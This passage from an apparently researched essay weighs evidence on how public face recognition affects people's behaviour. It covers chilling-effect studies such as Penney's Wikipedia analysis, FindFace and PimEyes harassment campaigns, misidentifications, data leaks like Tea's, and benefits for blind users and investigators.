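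That supports a modest version of the case for being known, in which people who feel watched do less harm but are no kinder. The effect would probably be smaller on the train. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*, which reviews the human studies before turning to dogs, suggests that images of eyes have less effect where people are already likely to be seen, and there are already forty people in the woman's carriage. A poster of eyes also can't identify anyone, so these experiments test the effect of feeling watched but not of the lasting record that face search would add.

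### Whose rules?

In 2005 a woman on a South Korean subway train refused to clean up after her dog, and another passenger put photographs of her online. According to an account cited by Cho and Kim, strangers found out who she was within days and dug into her past. People recognised her by her dog, bag and watch, and some asked for information about her parents and other relatives. Most passengers would agree that she was in the wrong, but nobody decided how much she should suffer or when it should stop. In the reputation models, by contrast, someone who refuses to help loses only some help from others.

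The models also don't specify what counts as bad conduct, so the same incentives can discourage conduct that harms nobody. Suppose the woman on the train belongs to a religious minority, and her faith, including wearing its symbol, is worth d to her. If her neighbours refuse favours worth b to anyone they know to be a member, she is better off giving up her faith and its symbol when qb > d, the same calculation that made helping worthwhile. With b at 4 and q at 0.25, she would give them up only if they were worth less than 1 to her. If everyone could look her up, q would be 1, and she would give them up if they were worth less than 4.

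A defender of reputation may not be able to count on a tolerant majority to leave her alone. The Baltimore mothers Jacobs described snubbed women of a different income or colour, and in a city the majority may not be the group that matters. Face search would make her known to every group at once, including the one that objected most strongly. The Korean judges cited this kind of pressure as a reason to protect anonymous speech, which lets people without social or political power criticise what most others believe. Experiments and surveys are needed to measure how much people hold back when others can identify them, but reputation gives them a reason to do so whether or not the group's rule is good.

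## What do people stop doing when others may identify them?

Researchers call it a chilling effect when people refrain from lawful behaviour because someone may observe or identify them. No published experiment seems to have let strangers look up the names of people around them. The closest evidence comes from people who knew photographs of them might reach their friends and parents. The largest studies concern people who feared a government.

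### Hiding the cigarette

Marder, Joinson and colleagues (2016), in *The extended 'chilling' effect of Facebook*, asked whether the prospect of appearing on Facebook changes what people do offline. They interviewed 28 students aged 19 to 22 at a British university, all of whom knew that what they did at a party might end up online. One student hid his cigarette behind his back when a camera came out so that his parents wouldn't see it. After a woman's boyfriend was furious about a picture of her on another man's shoulders, she began checking how close she stood to men whenever someone took photographs. Others avoided cameras or asked friends not to post the pictures.

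Most of these adjustments lasted a few seconds. The students hid their drinks and then went on drinking, and Marder's team found little sign that anyone had decided to stay sober. The interviewers may also have prompted some answers, because before asking students whether they had ever changed their behaviour, they described a student who threw away his cigarette when he saw a camera phone.

The second part of the study was an experiment with 80 male students. A researcher posed as an employee of a student travel company and offered each student a free trip, either to a theme park or to an adult entertainment club. Half of each group saw photographs of an earlier trip on a plain background. The others saw the same photographs on a mocked-up Facebook page and learned that they would have to add the company's representative as a friend so that the company could tag them in pictures. Each student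 then rated how likely he was to go and named the payment he would want, and the researchers multiplied the two.

Facebook made no significant difference to students offered the theme park. Among those offered the club, the Facebook group scored higher by about 0.7 standard deviations. (The published table shows a far larger gap, with scores of −1.86 and 5.34, but the decimal points seem to have slipped. Standardised scores must average zero across four equal groups, and −0.19 and 0.53 fit both that rule and the reported test.)

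That is a large effect, but each group had only 20 students, so a difference had to exceed about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is small, any statistically significant result from this experiment would overstate it.

The score is also an odd measure of chilling. If the tagging put a student off completely, his score would be low, because his low likelihood of going reduces the product. The result shows that men wanted more money to be seen at the club, but the trip was hypothetical, so the study did not observe anyone staying away.

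Even so, this study comes closest to the situation on the train, because the students feared the judgement of people who knew them. A stranger's photograph used to matter less because the stranger did not know whom to tag. If any of the forty passengers can identify a woman from her face, a photograph one of them takes can reach her parents or employer as easily as one taken by a friend.

### In front of strangers' cameras

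Ben Marder has since said that phones have made the effect more pervasive and that camera glasses will make it worse, according to Dazed's *In defence of being weird and embarrassing in public*. Most of the recent evidence is people's own accounts of their worries. The market-research firm YPulse found that 57 per cent of teenagers and 48 per cent of young adults worried about being "cringey" because someone might be filming them. YPulse's *"Dance like nobody's watching" doesn't work for Gen Z when everybody's filming* (2026) also describes audiences standing still at concerts, and venues that have banned phones from the dance floor to get people dancing again.

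Some people worry about more than looking silly. In Index on Censorship's *UK's Gen Z are increasingly censoring themselves online* (2026), a young man said he "absolutely" held back in person because people might find some of his political opinions offensive. ITV's *'It felt very predatory'* (2024) reported that women in Manchester were worried about going out after strangers filmed them on nights out and posted the videos.

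Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 293 people in China what they would do if someone nearby was recording with camera glasses. Across six situations, between 52 and 80 per cent said they would avoid the camera, and the share was highest in a shopping mall. Between 26 and 51 per cent said they would ask the wearer to stop. The share who would do nothing was 35 per cent in professional settings and 10 to 15 per cent elsewhere.

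The real figures are probably lower, because challenging a stranger takes more nerve than ticking a box in a survey. The participants also came from university mailing lists. Their answers show how people expect to deal with a camera they have noticed, but not whether they would stop going to the mall. Only 41 per cent thought the small recording light on such glasses was an adequate warning. People who cannot tell which glasses are recording might ignore them all or grow wary of everyone who wears a pair.

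Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, studied real behaviour among peers, though in a different setting. They surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared a subscription to an AI service, and interviewed 36 such users. People who share an account can often read each other's conversations with the model, and users who knew this quietly adjusted what they did, even if they hadn't caught anyone looking. The researchers began recruiting among their own contacts and did not measure how much people held back.

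### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, showing that the agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb", on a government list for monitoring social media. He added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

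Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. When Penney allowed for existing trends, he estimated an immediate drop of about 30 per cent, or just under 25 per cent without the article on Hamas, whose readership had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent at the same time, which leaves about 10 percentage points to attribute to the disclosures.

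Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with groups of articles that he expected to worry nobody.

| Articles | Estimated immediate drop |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% (not statistically significant) |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2% (not statistically significant) |

The gap between the terrorism and security articles is only 7 points here. After a correction for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the last, the drops are 25 per cent for the terrorism articles and 7 per cent for the security articles, a gap of 18 points. So traffic to the terrorism articles fell more, but the size of the difference depends on the method.

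The evidence on how long the effect lasted is weaker. Without the Hamas article, views rose by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month over the following 14 months. With that article included, the trend did not change significantly. The Hamas figures also show that curiosity can readily overcome caution. The article had 1.2 million views in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, even though Hamas was on the government's list.

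In an earlier, similar study, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for sensitive and neutral terms in 41 countries before and after June 2013. Penney reports that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent. The fall included personally sensitive terms as well as those likely to interest a government, according to a review of earlier research in Festic, Büchi and colleagues' *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). A spy agency has little reason to care about embarrassing searches, so some people may have been thinking of other audiences too.

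Other people may have kept searching on a different service. The same review describes a strong rise, from June 2013, in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. If part of the fall seen on Google came from people moving to a more private service, the disclosures changed where people searched more than what they looked for. The woman on the train has no similar alternative except covering her face.

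### Reminders of being watched

Web traffic cannot show why people stopped reading, so some researchers have run experiments that remind people of surveillance. In one published in 2016, the American communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring them online. She then asked how willing they would be to respond to a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made participants who accepted surveillance as necessary less willing to voice an opinion they thought was in the minority. In a later experiment, she showed 540 Americans website notices about either data collection or content moderation. Festic and colleagues report that both provoked negative feelings, but only the data collection notice had a chilling effect.

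People's reluctance to voice minority opinions also shows how hard it is to separate fear of the state from fear of peers. In a 2014 survey of 1,801 American adults by Keith Hampton and colleagues, people were more willing to discuss the Snowden affair in person than on social media. Those who thought that others disagreed with them were less willing to discuss it in either setting. At a dinner table, they were probably worried about the other guests more than the government.

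Festic and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment, with 827 people who were representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Over six weeks in 2023, participants received 19 prompts, one every three days, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. A random 70 per cent of the prompts mentioned digital surveillance. For example, one version of an article covered new abortion bans in American states, and the other covered women who were deleting period-tracking apps because of those bans. Everyone received both kinds of prompt, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to the two.

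After reading an article that included surveillance, people were less comfortable sharing their opinion on the topic, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. That is about half the average difference between men and women, with women less comfortable throughout. People who read about surveillance were also less likely to search for information on the topic and paste in a result, or to answer a personal question about it. If someone had an 80 per cent chance of doing each of these without surveillance in the article, including it would lower the chance to about 78 per cent for searching and 75 per cent for answering.

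These effects are small and not fully explained. The surveillance articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, a quarter of the amount by which they lowered people's comfort with sharing opinions. The articles may also have lowered comfort in another way, such as by making the topic itself seem riskier.

The effects were also mostly brief. People who happened to receive more surveillance articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching for information, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. In follow-up discussions with 33 participants, some said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university.

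### Protests and meetings

People who join a march expect others to see them, but not necessarily to learn their names. Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest* describes how police have used face recognition on protesters in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Chile. Indian police checked large crowds against a set of images that included "habitual protesters". Private people can take part as well. During the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, the Dallas police asked the public to send in videos of illegal activity, and some people protested by sending videos of K-pop stars.

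In August 2020 dozens of New York police officers surrounded the home of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, apparently after face recognition helped them find him through a photograph on his Instagram account. A court later dismissed the charges against him. Penney describes the case in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his 2025 book. Ingram has since campaigned less forcefully, withdrawn from social events and turned down what he called a "dream job". But a police siege would shake most people however the officers found the address, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of face recognition itself.

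In a 2019 survey published by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, a sizeable minority of Londoners, and a larger share of young people, said they would avoid events where the police used live face recognition. No study seems to have measured whether attendance actually fell. Zalnieriute notes that protest movements were gaining momentum around the world while governments expanded their surveillance. Any deterrent effect of face recognition was too small to stop that growth, although the crowds might have been larger without it.

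The risk of being identified by peers may deter people from small meetings more than from marches. The police seldom care who attends a support group for problem drinking, but a colleague or former husband might care a great deal.

### Silence or conformity?

In his book, Penney argues that people who feel threatened do what they think others expect of them, because there is safety in resembling the group. They may do so without noticing. A woman who feared that her fellow passengers could look her up might still talk to them, but about safer subjects and with more agreeable opinions. Lawyers usually describe chilling as people not saying lawful things for fear of punishment, which Penney argues misses most of what happens.

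Penney names four things that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty about the rules, threats aimed at a particular person, and the power of whoever is watching. He contrasts chilling with ordinary conformity, which psychologists can produce in a laboratory just by having peers watch. On this account, a curious passenger would chill people less than a police force would. Peers become more dangerous when they harass or stalk someone, especially in large numbers, and Penney counts such campaigns among the main causes of chilling.

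The theory also allows that people under threat may become more extreme to fit in if their group's norm is extreme. This would be consistent with the petition-signers who were slightly more abusive under their own names. But a theory that allows people to become either quieter or more extreme can explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, a researcher would have to establish what each group expects before observing its members, then check whether they move towards those expectations.

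### Do people really hold back?

Since *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), American courts have been wary of claims that surveillance deters people from exercising their rights. The plaintiffs in that case objected to the Army's gathering of information about civilians and said that the system's existence alone deterred them. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, ruling that allegations of a subjective "chill" are "not an adequate substitute" for a specific harm or the threat of one. It used similar reasoning in 2013 to reject a challenge to National Security Agency surveillance. These rulings decide who may sue and leave open whether people really hold back. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose 1978 account of chilling is still the standard one, thought its assumptions about human behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

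David Sklansky, an American law professor, finds little evidence for the broader claim that surveillance makes people timid and conventional. Everyday experience partly supports him, since people now post opinions, quarrels and holiday pictures that earlier generations would have kept to themselves, on services that record everything. But these posts show only what people chose to share. Marder's team cites a study of 3.9 million Facebook users, 71 per cent of whom censored at least one of their own posts within 17 days.

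Sceptics also point to the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. In a 2020 survey, between 20 and 45 per cent of Swiss internet users, depending on the activity, said that surveillance made them hold back online. An experiment by Festic and colleagues, some of whom had also run that survey, then found effects of a few percentage points at most. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the experiment measured the effect of one more reminder on people who had already been tracked for years. Still, it would be unwise to treat the survey figures, or the 80 per cent who said they would avoid a camera in a mall, as forecasts of what people will do. Penney answers that his Wikipedia figures record behaviour, so people's self-image could not have inflated them.

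Some studies of behaviour found little or no chilling effect. A study of more than seven million Facebook comments found slightly more deletions after a German law against online hate speech came into force, but no other sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people found that the national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and responded by guarding their privacy more carefully and becoming more politically active.

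People may also get used to being watched. In the Swiss experiment, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, more than any one article reduced it. But participants may have been getting used to the subject, or just to the questionnaire, and they became less willing to disclose personal information over the same period. Wang and colleagues found that people who had used camera glasses worried less about bystanders' privacy, whereas bystanders' concern did not fall with familiarity. Even if people did get used to being watched, they would not necessarily have regained their freedom, because someone who gave up dancing in public years ago may no longer feel any discomfort about it.

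### From governments to fellow passengers

Research on governments and companies suggests that some people change lawful behaviour merely because they learn that somebody could be watching, and the same probably applies when that somebody is a peer. Wikipedia's readers had no reason to think that an agent had picked them out, and the woman on the train would have no more reason to suspect any particular pair of glasses.

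Penney's figure of 10 percentage points concerns reading about terrorism by people who feared a government, so it is not an estimate of the effect when people fear other private individuals. A fellow passenger has less power over the woman on the train than a government does, but is much more likely to take an interest in her. Suppose the state has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing her 10,000 points of harm, and a peer has a 1 in 100 chance of doing her 10 points of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 points in both cases, so the state's greater power is not enough to determine which of them would make her more cautious.

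People would probably also avoid different subjects if they feared being identified by peers rather than by a government. Peers are more likely to care whom someone kisses, whether they drink and which clinic they visit than what they read about explosives. Even if the average effect is small, it could be large among people who fear someone in particular. The Snowden studies counted page views and searches, so they don't measure how many people would stay away from a place.

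An experiment could directly measure whether the chance of being identified keeps people away from an event. A library could hold the same talk on gambling addiction on several evenings and randomly assign each person on its mailing list to one evening. The first group's invitation would not mention cameras. The second group's would say, truthfully, that some of the audience would be wearing glasses that record. The third group's would add that the glasses could show the wearers the names of people present. The difference in turnout between the second and third groups would show the effect of being identifiable, beyond that of being filmed. A fourth evening, with police officers wearing the glasses, would test whether people react differently to the state than to their peers, and repeating the series for a year would test whether they get used to the glasses.

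The library would have to invite about 2,600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in attendance from 20 per cent of those invited to 17 per cent when people expect they could be identified. It would also need permission from everyone whose face the glasses could match. The people most afraid of being recognised would be the most likely to refuse, so the result would probably understate the effect. To test Penney's theory as well, the researchers would have to record what the audience asked and said, because people who came might still conform.

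The effect of filming would be easier to test at venues that ban phones. A club could choose at random which nights to ban them, and researchers could compare how many people danced on nights with and without the ban.

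## Who has been harmed and who has been helped so far?

Nobody has run an experiment like the library one, but people have used public search tools to identify strangers by their faces since 2016, and reporters, police and courts have recorded some of the results. The clearest harm was to women in pornography and sex work, whom groups of men identified and harassed. Recent stalking cases involving AI are weaker evidence, because in most of them nobody has shown that AI led the man to the woman. Face recognition has also helped blind people recognise friends and helped reporters identify a soldier involved in a massacre. Few of its other supposed benefits have been measured.

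### FindFace

FindFace, a Russian service released in February 2016, compared a photograph of a face with pictures on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. A VKontakte page usually shows its owner's name, so a single match could identify someone without the further searching that PimEyes requires. The developers said they wanted to help people make friends. Andrei Mima, a software engineer and early enthusiast, used it to find two women who had asked him to take their picture on a St Petersburg street six years earlier, according to Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016).

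That April the artist Egor Tsvetkov photographed passengers on the St Petersburg underground and matched them to their social media pages to show how invasive the tool was. He did by hand what the Harvard students automated eight years later. Three days after the press covered his project, users of the anonymous message board Dvach began looking for the pages of women who appeared in pornography or on Intimcity, a site that advertises prostitution. They saved copies of the pages in case the women deleted them, and messaged the women's relatives and friends about what they had found. They claimed to be morally outraged, but they also complained that such women ignored men like them.

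VKontakte banned the group organising the campaign after an anti-sexist community complained. FindFace's founder, Maxim Perlin, said he could not stop people using the service in this way, but offered to help trace those responsible. Global Voices published images from the campaign and VKontakte's notice blocking the group, so there is little doubt that it happened or that FindFace identified the women. It is not known how many women were targeted or how the messages affected their families and jobs.

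The company behind FindFace later withdrew the software from public use and sold it to the Moscow government, among others. By February 2019 Dvach users had found a replacement, FindClone, which cost about $5 a month. AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* describes how these users advised each other on whom to message about a woman, including her children's school friends. In December 2019 a member of a forum for escorts warned the others that clients were doing this.

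Subscribers with searches left over offered them to other users for free. In reply, people posted pictures of teenagers, stills from sex tapes and a photo of a woman who, the poster said, had "refused to hire me". One subscriber answered "No thanks" to a user asking for help to find his father, who had left ten years earlier.

Harassers did not always need face search. In 2020 Dvach users doxxed Russian actresses who had appeared in a pornographic film by the singer of the band Rammstein, and AlgorithmWatch found no sign that they had used it. A Russian feminist who received death threats for defending the actresses said that anyone wanting to persecute such women could have found them ten years earlier without these tools. She is probably right about determined groups and well-known performers. But if a woman advertises under an invented name, her face may be the only thing strangers can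 search for.

*Face Recognition in the Hands of Stalkers, Harassers, and Vigilantes*, by the American watchdog POGO, mentions a much larger project from 2019, in which a Chinese programmer claimed to have catalogued 100,000 women from adult websites so that men could check whether their girlfriends were among them. The programmer reportedly shut it down after a public outcry. The figure is the programmer's own, so it is better evidence of what somebody wanted to build than of what the software could do.

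### What AI did in the stalking cases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, reproduces a 2021 *Washington Post* investigation of PimEyes. Aaron DeVera, a security researcher, told the paper that PimEyes subscribers on 4chan and similar forums routinely offered to search for any face. Almost all the photographs showed girls and women, and came from social media or dating profiles or were taken covertly. One thread contained a collage about a teacher, with her driving licence, her wedding announcement and a picture of her house. The *Post* could not tell whether PimEyes had found the pictures, or whether they all showed the same woman.

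The article is good evidence that men used face search to pry into women's lives, but it does not connect any search to an attack. In its *Data Privacy Alert* (2024), the Cook County State's Attorney's office, which prosecutes crimes in the Chicago area, stated that people had used PimEyes for cyberstalking and doxxing, but it named no case.

Court cases give more detail, but in the two described here AI allegedly gave men new ways to humiliate women, and neither report credits it with finding them. Prosecutors in Massachusetts accused a man of harassing a professor for seven years. According to 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, he allegedly made fake nude pictures of her and set up a sex chatbot in her likeness that could give out her home address, which could send other men to her door. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting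 Georgia college student* (2026) reports that a man appeared in court in June 2026 over a campaign against the student that allegedly included fake accounts, racist messages and AI-made nudes.

Two men arrested in August 2026 seem to have used ordinary searching to find women they had seen online. Police in Batavia, Illinois, caught one man near a woman's house at 2.39 in the morning with burglary tools he had bought hours earlier. They said he had seen her on social media and then "researched them and found their address". Police in Kent, Washington, arrested the other for allegedly stalking a woman he had picked out online. Komando (2026), in *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met*, calls this a trend, but bases that on two arrests, and the page is sponsored by a firm that removes people's addresses from the web. Even so, the police statements show that a stranger can find someone's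 home after seeing their profile, and they don't mention any use of AI.

In 2019 a Japanese man told police that he had found a pop singer's home partly by comparing the railway station reflected in her eyes in a selfie with street images online. GeoSpy, a tool trained on millions of pictures, can estimate within seconds where someone took a photograph. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reports that some members of the public asked for help using it to stalk particular women. The founder refused, and the company closed the tool to the public.

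The most direct accounts of face recognition leading an abuser to his victim come from Moscow, where police ran the searches and the abusers needed no face-search subscription. A lawyer and the director of a women's shelter told AlgorithmWatch that when a woman fled to the city, her husband could report her missing, and police would use the city's cameras to look for her. The director knew of several cases, including one in which police detained a woman after a camera filmed her on the underground.

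An assistant can also expose the person using it. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that a Florida man pleaded guilty in a stalking case in August 2026 after ChatGPT had flagged him. A stalker who types his plans into a commercial chatbot leaves a record with the company, unlike one who browses a public register or runs a model on his own computer.

### Naming people for an audience

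In 2023 a TikTok account with 90,000 followers identified people from their faces to entertain viewers. Its owner took a screenshot of someone in a popular video, ran the face through a search service, and showed viewers the person's full name, social-media profile and sometimes their employer. Followers suggested targets in the comments. 404 Media's *The End of Privacy is a Taylor Swift Fan TikTok Account* reports that millions of people had liked the videos and that one of the people named felt "a bit violated really".

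The owner filmed each step, so it is clear that face search identified the people in the videos. TikTok said the account had broken no rules because it seemed to use only public information. The US Supreme Court had rejected that argument for rap sheets. The owner deleted dozens of videos about a week after the first report, apparently without being told to. Matthew, one of the people identified, was relieved and guessed that the owner, whom 404 Media had written about, "didn't like being in the spotlight". The reports mention distress but not threats or lost jobs, though anyone who saw a video could have kept the name.

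Covert filming with camera glasses has also harmed women, so far mostly without face search. In October 2025 the University of San Francisco warned students about a man in Ray-Ban Meta glasses who was approaching women on campus with unwanted comments and questions about dating, and who might be posting videos of them online. The women complained that he had filmed them, which he could do without knowing their names. Once such a video is online, though, someone running an account like the one on TikTok can find the names.

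### Wrong names

Amateur detectives named the wrong people long before face search. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users compared photographs by eye and wrongly decided that a missing student was one of the bombers. His family later learned that he had died. Face search software makes such guesses faster and adds a match score that looks like proof.

In March 2022 the Russian embassy in London posted a video of a woman who said she was in the besieged Ukrainian city of Mariupol. Half an hour later the Dutch journalist Henk van Ess wrongly identified her on Twitter as a woman from Magadan, in Russia's far east. He had relied on a PimEyes result and a "confidence score" from Microsoft's face software. He later posted that the match was wrong, but when AlgorithmWatch looked, the thread still included the Magadan woman's picture and a link to a summer camp she had once attended.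 Van Ess defended showing every step of an investigation so that newcomers could learn and his peers could correct him. That is a reasonable way to teach, but the woman in Magadan had not agreed to be used as an example.

A false match can do much more harm if people believe it. According to POGO, after the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, a face-recognition error led the authorities to put an American college student on their public list of suspects, and she received a wave of death threats. Although officials rather than amateurs made the mistake, the threats came from people who had only seen her name and face on the list.

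Careful investigators treat a face match as a lead. Aric Toler of Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, told AlgorithmWatch that he compares moles, freckles, scars and the shape of the ear lobes, then looks for separate evidence such as a matching phone number. His method works because lookalikes are unlikely to share a mole. It also takes time that an amateur racing to be first won't want to spend.

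### Nine million uploaded pictures

Pictures that people upload to search companies can also leak. In 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found more than 9 million image files belonging to ClarityCheck, an American lookup service, in online storage that needed no password. They included profile pictures and screenshots of adults, teenagers and children, in folders with names such as "faces", according to Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026). A second mistake exposed email addresses and phone numbers.

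ClarityCheck disputed that the images were public, arguing that nobody could find them without an address that search engines did not list. Fowler had found that address in the website's code, which any visitor could read. Information Security Buzz reported that some of the files were more than 14 days old, although the company had promised in its terms to delete images after that time. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* reports that the company secured the data quickly, but Arntz (2026), in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, reports that it ignored Fowler's earlier alerts and acted only after *WIRED* contacted it in July.

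The exposure is well established, but nobody has found evidence that anyone misused the images. ClarityCheck advertises that it can identify anyone in a photo but says it does not use facial recognition, so the exposed files were pictures and not necessarily face templates. The breach was unusual because it put the people in the pictures at risk, and some of them probably never knew that anyone had looked them up. Customers had ticked a box to confirm that they had the right to upload each image.

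### Recognising people you know

Blind people have one of the strongest claims to face recognition, because sighted people can already recognise friends across a room. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments*, built a bot for Facebook Messenger that learned what a user's friends looked like from their tagged photographs. When the user pointed a phone at a friend, the bot gave the friend's name and facial expression. Six people with visual impairments used it in daily life and kept diaries. Most found it helpful, but they thought it made too many mistakes, and they had trouble aiming a camera at a face they couldn't see.

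Glasses would solve part of the aiming problem, since they point where the wearer's head does. Six people are too few to show how often such a tool works, and the researchers did not test whether it improved the participants' social lives. The bot's design matters more here than the numbers, because it searched only the user's friends. Microsoft's Seeing AI, a free app for blind people, similarly lets users save the faces of people they want to recognise.

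Perhaps one person in fifty has prosopagnosia, a difficulty in recognising faces, sometimes even those of close relatives. Many recognise people by their voice, hair and walk instead. An alert when a friend comes near ought to help them and, for the same reason, the veterans with brain injuries whom Meta's Andrew Bosworth mentioned. Researchers seem to have built prototypes but not run a large trial, so the case for a benefit rests on how well the tool fits the problem.

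The best-known evidence of help for people with failing memories comes from a camera without face recognition. *The use of a wearable camera, SenseCam* (Berry, Kapur and colleagues, 2007) describes Mrs B, a woman whose memory had been badly damaged by inflammation of the brain. She wore the camera, which took several hundred pictures a day, and looked through the pictures afterwards. She could then remember about 80 per cent of recent events, compared with 49 per cent when she used a written diary, and she still remembered them months after she last saw the pictures.

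Mrs B was one patient, and dementia gets worse over time, so others may not benefit as much. Her camera also photographed everybody she met. Hers is a rare case in which continuously recording other people had a measured benefit, and it required neither their names nor a web search.

Woodrow Hartzog, a theorist of obscurity, thinks companies use benefits like these as a pretext. He told NPR that he could not see a world "where humanity is better off with facial recognition than without it" (Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*). Meta's leaked plan to launch its recognition feature first at a conference for the blind gives his suspicion some support. But that suspicion is not an argument against a tool that identifies only a blind user's friends, as long as the tool stays limited to them.

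### Checking a date

Women who meet men through dating apps have a practical reason to look them up. In December 2025, survivors sued the companies behind Hinge and Tinder, alleging that the apps could remove serial rapists but did not, according to The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of "Accommodating Rapists"* (2025). Any woman who believes the allegation will want to check for herself. A man can invent a name for his profile more easily than he can change his face, so face search may find a conviction that a search for his name would miss.

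The protection this gives depends on what the records hold. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 men on an app have assaulted someone, and that two of them have a conviction a searcher could find. A perfect search warns women about those two and returns nothing on the other 18, who may now seem safer. If the search also attaches someone else's record to one man in a hundred, it will wrongly flag about ten more. The record shown would then be correct for only two of the twelve men flagged, or 17 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a date-checking service needs to be very accurate when few of the men it checks have a record.

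Companies are selling such checks anyway. In September 2026 a data broker launched a service called Stud or Dud (SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Sep '26)*, 2026). Other sites search Tinder by face, which Tinder does not allow. They advertise this as a way to catch a cheating partner, and paid creators made the popular videos praising one of them. Reporters who tested the sites could find a particular person's profile, see roughly where that person had been and follow changes to their pictures (404 Media's *Viral ‘Cheater Buster’ Sites Use Facial Recognition*). The same search would let a violent man find a woman who has fled him and started dating again.

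Giorgi Gobronidze of PimEyes lists protection from scams among the legitimate uses of his face search service, but checking for fraud often doesn't require face search. Arntz points out that an ordinary reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture rather than for the same face, can show whether a seller or suitor has stolen a profile photograph. Neither kind of search will find the source of an AI-generated face, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that a profile is genuine.

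### The Tea app

Tea, an app launched in 2023, was meant to help women protect each other. They could post about men they had dated, warn other women and run background checks. To keep men out, Tea asked users for a selfie and, at one time, a photo of an identity document. In July 2025 it reached the top of Apple's US App Store.

That same week, Tea confirmed that somebody had got into its old storage system. Its statement, quoted in Willison's *Official statement from Tea on their data leak* (2025), listed about 72,000 images, of which about 13,000 were the selfies and identity documents and 59,000 came from posts, comments and messages. Willison noted that many of the photographs still carried hidden camera data, which can include where a picture was taken. Days later, Tea admitted that private messages were also affected (Associated Press, *Tea, the dating app designed to be safe for women,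 shuts down*, 2025). There were about 1.1 million of them, some with phone numbers.

Tea has confirmed the breach, but its effect on the women is less certain. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit say it led to widespread online harassment (The Deep Dive's *Women’s Dating Safety App Faces Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breaches*), and Tea faced ten class actions by 8 August, according to The Express Tribune's *Tea app faces 10 class-action lawsuits after data breach* (2025). No advanced AI was involved. The women were exposed because the app had collected proof of their identities and failed to secure it. A woman who had warned others about a violent man now had to worry that he could read her message and see her driving licence.

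Men also complained about Tea. The app was for women only, so a man could not see what users wrote about him, and if it was false, he might know only that women had stopped replying. The lawyer Aaron Minc told the Associated Press that men could sue users who spread false and defamatory statements. Suing is slow and expensive, though, and a man has to know about the post first. Lawsuits can also fail. In May 2025 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a privacy suit by a man whom women had criticised in "Are We Dating the Same Guy", a Facebook group with a similar purpose (Fortune (2025)).

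Nobody knows how many accusations on Tea were true or how many assaults its warnings prevented. The app probably helped some women avoid dangerous men, though some men probably lost dates because of false accusations. TeaOnHer, an imitation for men, appeared within weeks and exposed its own users' driving licences. Apple removed both apps from its store in October 2025.

### Journalists and crime victims

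The strongest cases for searching a stranger's face involve serious crimes. In 2022 reporters from the Russian outlet IStories used FindClone and surveillance footage obtained by the *New York Times* to help identify a soldier involved in the execution of nine unarmed civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. The soldier's wife told a reporter by phone that the picture was fake and that her husband was clean-shaven. Other researchers used FindClone to find the families of dead and captured Russian soldiers and ask them what they knew, while state propaganda was denying the war.

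After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, volunteers used PimEyes to look for rioters. Conor Nolan, a photo researcher in London, told the *Washington Post* that one of his first searches turned up a suspect's mugshot from ten years earlier. He said he was not comfortable with the technology but would use it again.

Both sides of a conflict can use these tools. In July 2019 an anti-corruption project published the names of Moscow police officers photographed beating demonstrators, probably after identifying them with FindClone. A few days later, a website appeared that claimed to identify the demonstrators. Some officers complained of threats, but the demonstrators had more to fear, because the police could arrest them. Disputes in the United States over whether the public may unmask immigration officers raise the same problem.

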